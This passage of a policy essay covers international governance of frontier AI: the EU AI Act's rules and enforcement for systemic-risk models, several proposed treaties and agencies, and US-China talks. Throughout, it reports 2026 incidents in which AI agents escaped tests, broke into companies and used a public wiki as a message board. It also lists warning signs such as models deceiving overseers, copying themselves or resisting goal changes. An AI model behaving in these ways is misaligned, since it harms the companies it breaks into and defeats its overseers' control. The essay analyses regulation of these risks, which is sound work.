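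The fight over Hungary gave sceptics another argument, that the EU uses its funds for political ends. Brussels Signal's *How EU funds are now a political weapon to enforce Brussels ideology* (2026) makes this complaint, and Kinga Gál, a member of the European Parliament from Orbán's party, called the proceedings a "political witch-hunt" (The European Conservative, *EU Parliament Condemns Hungary for Protecting Its National Sovereignty*). The timing of the payments gives the complaint some support. The Commission released money to Hungary just before needing Orbán's cooperation on Ukraine, and released Poland's money before the new government there had passed its main reforms.

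The EU's defenders reply that every member joined voluntarily and can leave, as Britain did in 2020. Faludi (2020) notes that the EU has only the powers that member states give it by treaty, and every state has to ratify a new treaty. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued in 2002 that the EU mostly does jobs that democracies already give to unelected experts and judges at home, such as running a central bank or policing competition. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix answered in 2006 that voters can replace a national government whose policies they dislike, but have no comparable way to remove the EU's leaders.

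Follesdal and Hix are more convincing where the EU makes choices that divide people, such as how many refugees each country should take. Moravcsik's defence is stronger for technical safety. Few voters want to elect nuclear inspectors, and testing whether an AI model can escape is closer to that kind of work. But whether to stop a profitable technology altogether is a political choice, and Follesdal and Hix's objections would apply fully to an unelected agency that made it.

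Many Europeans seem to accept the EU's authority because they trust their own politicians even less. In the EU's own survey in spring 2025, about half of respondents tended to trust the EU, while just over a third tended to trust their national government. This acceptance may not last. Bröhmer (2026), in *Globalisation and Sovereignty*, argues that hostility to established institutions is especially damaging to a technocratic body with as many layers as the EU.

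### Could the rest of the world copy it?

In *How to Escape the Sovereignty Trap*, Bess (2022) sees the EU's history as proof that peoples who used to fight one another can dismantle national sovereignty one step at a time. Noema's *Nationhood Revisited* goes further and calls shared sovereignty a better model than the UN for threats such as AI getting out of control. Europe does show that former enemies can share sovereignty. France and Germany fought three wars in 70 years, and courts in both countries now apply EU law. But Bess gives five reasons why the model can't simply be extended to the whole world, some stronger than others.

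Cultural and political differences are much wider worldwide than within Europe, and the political ones are the most serious obstacle. Direct effect works only if national judges can rule against their own government. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. American courts are independent, but even they don't treat international rulings the way Dutch and Italian courts treat rulings from the EU's court in Luxembourg. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts unless Congress made it law. Differences of religion or custom matter less, since countries with little in common already follow the same air traffic rules.

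Bess's point about inequality is almost as strong. After adjusting for prices, income per person in Luxembourg is about four times Bulgaria's, while in the United States it is well over fifty times Burundi's. The EU spends about a third of its budget helping poorer regions catch up, and no global body has funds on that scale. This money made membership attractive to Poland and Hungary, and the EU could later withhold it.

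The backlash against globalisation has grown since Bess wrote. The United States has turned against global rules on tax and AI, and nationalist parties have gained ground across Europe. But the backlash is not permanent. No other member state followed Britain out of the EU, and Hungarians replaced the EU's most determined opponent with a government that wanted to cooperate. A backlash can delay a treaty for years, but it is a weaker reason than the others to think a treaty will never happen.

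The weakness of global cultural institutions such as UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, is probably the least important of the five. The United States is due to leave UNESCO for the third time at the end of 2026. But Europe's cultural programmes came late too. Erasmus, its student exchange scheme, began in 1987, 30 years after the Treaty of Rome. Governments integrated because they wanted peace and trade, and friendships between Europeans mostly came later.

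Rising xenophobia did damage inside the EU, as the disputes over asylum show. It would be less of a problem for an AI agency, which wouldn't require countries to admit migrants. But it could still make foreign inspectors unwelcome, and it makes politicians more willing to believe the worst about a rival country's laboratories.

### How long integration takes

Integration on the European model would be slow even if every obstacle disappeared. The first six members agreed to integrate their coal and steel industries in 1951. Direct elections to the European Parliament followed in 1979, the single market in 1993 and the euro in 1999. The EU had no rule allowing it to withhold funds over weak courts until 2021, and the Court of Justice did not find a country in breach of the EU's founding values themselves until April 2026.

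Bess imagined a similar pace for the world in a chapter of Holm and Deese's *How Democracy Survives*. In his fictional history, worsening climate change persuades most people to accept limits on national sovereignty in 2040. A reformed Security Council with weighted votes follows in about 2060, and a world parliament and court in about 2080. By 2152 a UN agency uses AI systems smarter than people to catch rogue teams that try to build superintelligent machines. The story depends on strong global institutions being in place before anyone comes close to losing control, but the break-ins of 2026 happened before such institutions existed.

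The EU's forerunner, the European Coal and Steel Community, is a quicker precedent. France's foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed it in May 1950, and it was running by August 1952. Its High Authority could demand information from companies and fine them. It covered only coal and steel, chosen because no country could arm for war without them. Chips might play a similar role in an agreement on AI. The community needed only six willing governments to start, and one of them, West Germany, accepted shared control partly because the Allies were already restricting its steel industry.

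The same six governments then signed a treaty to create a common European army. The French parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954, and the EU still has no common army. Governments that think of frontier AI mainly as a source of military power may be no more willing to share control of it than of their armies.

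## The EU AI Act: one regulator for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets binding rules for the most capable AI models. It is the nearest thing to a cross-border law on loss of control over AI. All 27 member governments endorsed the text in February 2024, and the European Parliament passed it the next month by 523 votes to 46.

Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and national authorities enforce much of it. *Article 88* gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly. Having a single regulator prevents developers from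 seeking out the most lenient national authority.

### Which models the strictest rules cover

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control as one such risk, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

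The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier example of an IAEA for AI, about 2,900 chips could do that many in 100 days. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

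Small models keep getting more capable, so the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on its capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can operate. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Commission to such a model. The Commission can change the threshold itself without a new law, unless the Parliament or the member states object. These provisions solve much of the problem with a fixed threshold, but someone still has to notice that a small model is dangerous.

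### What developers have to do

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these brief duties into detailed steps. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Christoph notes that companies that don't sign can expect more questions from the AI Office.

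To prevent loss of control, signatories must look for warning signs, such as a model that deceives its overseers, copies itself or resists changes to its goals. They must define risk levels in advance, decide which are acceptable, and refrain from developing or using a model that exceeds the acceptable levels. They also send the AI Office a report on each new model, usually let outside experts test it, and guard against a model stealing its own weights.

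The weak point is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable and then reports on itself. Campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament raised this in an open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about compute and test results. Still, the AI Act is a clear advance on the OECD's reporting system, because a company that gives the AI Office a false answer can face a large fine, whereas one that gives the OECD a false answer can be removed from a list.

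The code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident:

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

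The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The five-day deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its models on 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July to report it. Five days is quick by most regulators' standards, but an escaped model could copy itself to other machines within minutes.

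Some incidents may never reach the AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so a model's near-escape would probably not count. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

### What the AI Office can do

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents and information from any developer of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give whoever runs the tests access to the model, including its source code if necessary.

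Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission can then require a developer to meet its obligations or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from sale, or recall it, which means getting customers to stop using it. The AI Office may first hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises from those talks legally binding.

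The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that the same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly or refuses access to a model. The Commission can fine companies for negligence as well as for deliberate breaches, which matters because nobody intended the break-ins of 2026.

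In a made-up example, a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion could earn an extra 1%, or €200 million, by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. The maximum fine would be €600 million. If the AI Office has a one in four chance of discovering and proving the breach, the expected fine is at most €150 million, so the developer can expect to profit from releasing early. For the expected fine to exceed the gain, the AI Office would need a better than one in three chance of success, even if it always imposed the maximum.

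Losing the European market would cost more. If the same developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it would lose €4 billion a year. But it could keep training the model in California and selling it everywhere else. If it had published the weights, a recall could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

The AI Office also lacks some of Euratom's powers over nuclear plants. The rules for models do not allow its staff to enter a laboratory uninvited or put a company under outside management. A developer can challenge any of the Commission's decisions at the Court of Justice, which can cancel or change a fine. This protects companies from arbitrary treatment, but cases can take a long time. Intel contested a €1.06 billion competition fine from 2009 until 2024, when the Court confirmed its cancellation.

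### The first four months of enforcement

The EU unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff but no power to issue fines. The think tank Pour Demain wants the EU to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office also had an embarrassing start. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office.

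The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. The letters went mainly to companies that had not been talking informally with the AI Office.

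On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall their models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), Brussels had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to test them.

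On the day of Regnier's warning, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software library, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the library for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. The Commission told reporters that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report, while Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not file one.

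In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what changes they had made. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

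The Commission had announced no fine, recall or formal finding against either company by early December. Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report after a break-out.

Three weeks from new powers to first requests is quick. But under a similar law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and took until December 2025 to fine it €120 million. At the same pace, a case over the break-ins would end in late 2028. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, with its formal powers in reserve. That is a reasonable way for a small team to get information from companies that know far more than it does, but it works less well if companies learn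 that they can keep talking indefinitely.

### Does the law cover a model that escapes during a test?

The main legal dispute is whether the AI Office can act on the 2026 break-ins. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "never envisaged" agents escaping from tests (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). He thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped model as one that a company has put into service.

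A Commission official answered that the AI Office will not enforce the rules during testing, but can act once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports a broader view from the Commission, that developers' duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The two statements are consistent only if developers have duties during testing that the Commission will not enforce until something goes wrong.

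Both sides could find support in the wording of the exemption. It does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but lawmakers had planned trials in mind, so a simulation that reaches real companies because of a faulty setting is hard to classify. A developer also can't use the exemption for a version it already sells in Europe. If a case reaches the Court of Justice, a ruling could take years.

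Even if the Commission wins, it would be acting after the escape, but the most important precautions are those a developer takes beforehand. The code of practice may help, because its signatories also promised to manage risks during development. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should spell out what they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems. Pandit also warned that a company facing a restriction could say it had shut down the model and moved to another.

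Victims might instead sue under new EU product liability rules, which cover software and which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of the product against its will. That would be true of an escaped AI model almost by definition, so Gori asks whether regulators should assess what the developer did to prevent the escape.

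### Armies, internal models and developers outside Europe

The AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that also sells the same model to businesses still has to follow the rules for the commercial version. But a ministry could train a model solely for its armed forces without telling the AI Office. Governments kept this exemption because national security remains their own responsibility under the EU treaties.

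Models that a company uses only internally are a more immediate problem. The main duties begin when a developer makes a model available on the EU market, which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines as supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of business. A developer that keeps a model for its own research doesn't supply it to anyone. The Act's preamble exempts purely internal uses that don't affect customers or people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The preamble guides judges but doesn't bind them, so developers can't be certain whether the duties cover internal models.

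This gap could matter more than the military one. A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. If the model writes code or runs experiments there, it already has access to many of the machines it would need to escape.

The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so a Chinese developer with European customers has the same duties as an American one. This makes it broader than the OECD's reporting system, which Chinese developers cannot join. But a developer with no European customers has no duties under the Act, even if its model could hack a European hospital.

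A company can withhold a model from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with its new Llama models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Under the Commission's guidelines, another company that builds such a model into a product for Europe takes on the original developer's duties. This protects European customers but does nothing to make the laboratory that trained the model more careful.

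### From proposal to enforcement

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models 63 months later. That is three and a half times as long as the 18 months in Gan's scenario of rapid AI progress. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member states worked out most of them in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and reached a deal that December. Enforcement began 32 months after the deal, and for a year of that time developers had duties but the Commission could not punish them.

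The EU has changed the law much faster. The Commission proposed an amendment called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, the changes reversed nothing already in force and added two new bans. The amendment did not delay the powers over general-purpose models.

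However, the amendment expanded the AI Office's job to include supervising AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and those that form part of the largest online platforms. The postponement gives national authorities time they seem to need. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who would be their main contact for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025.

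The amendment took eight months, which suggests that the EU could close the gap over testing fairly soon if governments agreed to. But the same process could also be used to weaken the rules for frontier models.

### Will EU rules spread abroad?

The EU's defenders argue, with good reason, that its law can have influence beyond Europe. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules become global standards. Companies want access to some 450 million fairly rich consumers, and it is often cheaper to make one product for everybody than a separate version for Europe. After the EU required phones to use a common charging port, Apple put it in iPhones worldwide.

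The Brussels effect should be strongest for precautions that a developer can't take separately for each market. A developer trains a model once for all its markets, and it can't protect the weights from theft in one market but not another. The effect is weaker for precautions tied to a model's release. A developer could launch a model in the United States, finish its safety tests over the next few months and then offer it in Europe. Until then, everyone, including Europeans, would be exposed to a model that hadn't been fully tested.

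Other governments can also copy the law. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a compute threshold for its safety duties too, though the government has delayed fines for at least a year. Christoph expects regulators elsewhere to build on the AI Office's work if it produces useful safety information rather than paperwork that only satisfies the law.

The EU's threat to exclude a model is less believable because Europe is weak in building frontier AI. Mistral AI, in France, is the EU's best-known developer, but the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters. If the Commission recalled a leading American model, European companies and hospitals that depended on it would suffer at once, and they might have no equally good replacement. Phone makers had no such advantage over the EU, because Europeans could buy from another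 company.

In June 2026 the American government blocked Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, a step the Commission has only threatened to take. Cornelißen advises European project managers to treat the loss of a model as a separate risk and to test an alternative.

The American government also opposes EU regulation of its technology companies. President Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs over European digital rules. In December 2025, weeks after the fine on X, the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. American companies and voters had no say in the AI Act, so complaints about its reach have some basis. But any country can set conditions for products sold on its territory, as the United States does.

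American politics may be shifting. In October the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic its own demands for documents on safety incidents. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU has since renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, sees a chance to work with Congress, though she expects it to take time. Virkkunen is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, because incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often involve several countries and are likely to happen again.

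## Proposals for a new treaty or agency for advanced AI

Since 2023 researchers have designed dozens of treaties and agencies for advanced AI, mostly by recombining parts of existing institutions. Negotiators of a global agreement could borrow from these designs. Governments already have one binding treaty on AI, adopted in 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. But it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies.

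### From functions to draft treaties

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed the jobs that international bodies might need to do and grouped them into four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement about risks and opportunities, as the IPCC does for climate change.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. Its models include the IAEA and the UN's civil aviation agency.
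- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, much as the partnership Gavi does with vaccines.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers, computing power and models together, like the European physics laboratory CERN.

The UN's scientific panel now does much of the first job. The second job matters most for preventing loss of control of AI, but Ho and colleagues said only that the organisation might check compliance. They expected the organisation to struggle to keep its standards up to date and to persuade states to join.

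In *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos counted 49 proposals for new bodies. They warned that people who model their plans on organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much the world has changed, since governments now often prefer to extend an existing body or sign a non-binding agreement. Researchers have still kept proposing new institutions, and the later designs contain much more detail about what developers may not do.

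### Limits on training

Most designs limit training runs by the compute they use, but researchers disagree about where to set the limit. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds for regulating training runs ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Their own "conditional AI safety treaty" would let AI safety institutes, government bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute, set the threshold. Developers could exceed it only if the institutes tested each model during development and were satisfied that it posed no unacceptable risk. Accredited private auditors could check developers' security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, member governments would have to make sure development paused.

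This treaty could probably start soonest, because safety institutes already test some models. It would ideally cover military AI, which the EU's AI Act leaves out. Its main weakness is that governments would enforce the rules against their own developers, and it sets no penalty for a government that doesn't. The Anti-Bribery Convention also relies on national prosecutors, which has made its enforcement very uneven.

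Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, suggest that countries agree on broad aims first and add firm duties later in separate protocols, as they did for climate change. A protocol on safety would sort AI systems into four tiers:

1. If the risk to global safety is negligible, no common rules apply.
2. If it is manageable, developers and users need a licence under common standards.
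3. If it is tolerable, only a joint international laboratory may develop or run the system.
4. If it is unacceptable, nobody may build the system until adequate safeguards exist.

A political council would set the boundaries between the tiers and could impose sanctions. A scientific commission would assess the risks, an agency would monitor compliance and an adjudicator would settle disputes. Like Baruch's atomic authority, the laboratory would have a monopoly on the most dangerous permitted work, which would end the race between companies and countries at that level.

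Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators typically require a reactor's chance of severe core damage to be less than one in 10,000 per year. Nobody can calculate such a figure for frontier AI, so Cass-Beggs and colleagues would base decisions on the most cautious reasonable estimate. If experts put a model's yearly risk of catastrophe anywhere between one in a million and one in 100, the council would have to assume one in 100. As long as experts disagree this much, the rule could ban most frontier models. That prospect is a good reason for developers to improve the measurement of risk, but also for their governments not to sign.

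Two-step agreements can also stall after the first step. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions, took effect only in 2005.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

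The treaty would also give owners 120 days to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared buildings that inspectors can visit. The limit is low because nobody would supervise smaller clusters. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to do 10²⁴ calculations, so cheating with them would be impractical. But at the rate of improvement assumed in the earlier example of an IAEA for AI, after three years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 27 days.

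Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances frontier AI. They would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on compute alone would eventually fail or require governments to monitor people's home computers.

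An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only if both agreed. Members would deny chips to countries outside the treaty. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and then disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. The strikes on Iran show that such interventions can leave inspectors knowing much less about what a country has.

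In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that if developers trained a model that was dangerous to run, inspectors would have to control its use as well as further training, which would be much more intrusive. The models that broke into companies in 2026 don't seem capable of causing a global catastrophe, but they make it harder to assume that existing models are safe to leave in use.

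### Controls on access and pressure through reputation

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer wants the EU to start a body whose only task would be preventing AI catastrophes. It would not cover privacy, bias or market regulation, because countries disagree too much about them. States, companies, researchers and civil society groups would run it together, and an emergency team could meet within hours.

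The body's power would come from application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software use a model running on the developer's machines. APIs for high-risk models would go on a register, ideally with their own internet domain, .aiapi. A developer that broke the rules could lose its place on the register, and its access keys could stop working. Bayer sees this as a way to enforce rules without relying on governments to punish violators.

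Controls on APIs can restrict customers, but a developer can train and run a model without an API, and anyone who downloads the model's weights can also run it without one. Bayer acknowledges that closed systems and unregistered APIs could get around the controls. Bayer also considers the EU neutral enough for all sides to trust, though the American government is less likely to trust it than most of the world is.

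The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) would build on the UN instead. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and most of the report's contributors come from Chinese companies and research institutes, including Alibaba and Tencent. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. The report is a better guide than the Western proposals to what Chinese institutions might accept, though it isn't a statement of Chinese policy.

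The report proposes a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly. It would set standards, review how well countries keep their commitments and publish the results. Later treaties could add binding duties. Developers would have to carry out standard risk assessments and share information. The main penalty for countries that broke the rules would be damage to their reputation.

For emergencies, the World Internet Conference suggests joint procedures for suspending risky experiments, halting a model's deployment or freezing flows of money. These would be strong powers, but the report also favours decisions by consensus, so the country running the experiment could presumably refuse. The report also opposes export controls, which would be the most practical way to stop a country that ignored the platform.

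### The five designs side by side

| Design | What it forbids or requires | Who decides | How it checks compliance | What happens to violators and non-members | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty: Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a compute threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | National safety institutes | Model tests, audits, records of chip sales, inspections | Governments enforce the rules at home; trade and shared benefits could attract outsiders | The EU's AI Act, but with national enforcement |
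| Framework convention: Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Licences, a joint laboratory or a ban, depending on risk | A political council with scientific advice | An agency monitors states and companies | Sanctions; outsiders could lose access to compute | The UN climate convention, with a laboratory like Baruch's authority |
| Ban on superintelligence: Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ calculations and no research that advances frontier AI | The United States and China, each with a veto | Inspectors at declared chip sites, intelligence, interviews | Sanctions, then disruption; no chips for non-members | A two-member Security Council with its own IAEA |
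| API register: Bayer | Transparency and risk reduction before release | States, companies, researchers and civil society | Certification and oversight of registered APIs | Removal from the register and loss of access keys | The OECD's public list, with technical controls and EU leadership |
| UN platform: World Internet Conference | Standard risk assessments and shared information | A UN body, mainly by consensus | Regular reviews of each country | Damage to reputation | The UN General Assembly with OECD-style review |

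Unlike Belfield's allied partnership, none of the five is built like NATO. The international institution that Stubb and Støre called for could take any of these forms, since the call's signers agreed only to explore the idea.

The designs would have dealt differently with the break-ins of 2026. Auditors under the conditional treaty might have found the faulty connection to the internet before a test began. Under MIRI's treaty, developers could not have trained such large models, but the world would have lost whatever benefits those models bring. Bayer's register would probably have missed tests that did not use a registered API. The UN platform might have warned other countries sooner, but reviews of national policy would have been unlikely to catch one contractor's mistake.

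### Bess's plan for the UN

All five designs either work within today's UN or go around it, but Bess would rebuild it. His reforms would enlarge the Security Council, abolish the veto, and weight each country's vote by its population and economic power. They would also give the UN military and economic means to deal with "rogues, cheaters, or fanatics". National governments would keep most of their work, leaving the UN only global matters such as military security, climate change and dangerous technologies.

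In *Global Government in a World of Democracies and Dictatorships*, Bess (2022) proposes a world constitution, a world court and a UN Office for Emerging Technologies. He presents these as the end of a "century-long" process driven by crises that countries can't handle alone.

Under weighted voting, a country's vote could be the average of its share of the world's population and its share of the world economy. By a rough calculation, the United States, with about 4% of the people and 26% of output, would then have 15% of the votes, and China, with about 17% of each, would have 17%. If decisions needed two thirds of the votes, even the two countries together would fall just short of the share needed to block one. This would solve the problem of the veto, but the two leading AI powers would have to accept limits that others could impose on them.

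Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could block the abolition of its veto, because two thirds of UN members, including all five, must ratify an amendment to the UN Charter. Governments have enlarged the Council only once, from 11 members to 15 in 1965.

A new AI agency could adopt weighted voting without any change to the UN Charter. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has used it since the 1940s. But the IMF's most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so it has a veto there too. Powerful countries usually accept weighted voting when the weights and thresholds protect them.

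Bess's timetable is a bigger problem than his voting rules. *Taking the United Nations Up a Notch* (Bess, 2022) places a "second wave" of UN reforms in the latter half of this century, mainly to regulate biotechnology and remove carbon dioxide from the air. In Bess's fictional history, the Council adopts weighted votes in about 2060. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for AI taking over AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. Even if the latest of these dates were four times as far away as forecast, AI would take over AI research in the late 2050s, before the Council adopted weighted votes.

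Bess is right that small reforms can add up to large ones over several generations. That is a good reason to start reforming the UN, but governments can't count on those reforms to keep control of AI. Bess also draws hope from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, and this part of his argument is more useful in the short term. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites despite decades of hostility, and they did not need a world constitution to do it.

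### Will the United States and China join?

None of these agreements would work well without the United States and China, and neither country has agreed to limit its AI developers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused without enforcing the pause worldwide, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

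The United States and China have at least started talking. President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was due to meet by November. It covers both risks and benefits, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Its subject is broader than its name suggests, because the leaders had decided to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

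The US and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the summit between Trump and Xi as producing few breakthroughs, and contrasted Trump's repeated dismissals of the danger with Xi's view that AI must develop under human control. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported China's account of the talks, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

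An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, the American government could explain what had happened before China treated it as an attack. But each government would share only what it knew and chose to disclose, and the channel would not slow either country's developers.

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union started in a similar way. The two countries set up a hotline in 1963, agreed to their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972 and accepted inspections on each other's territory in 1987, 24 years after the hotline. If the United States and China moved at the same pace on AI, American inspectors would enter Chinese data centres in about 2050.

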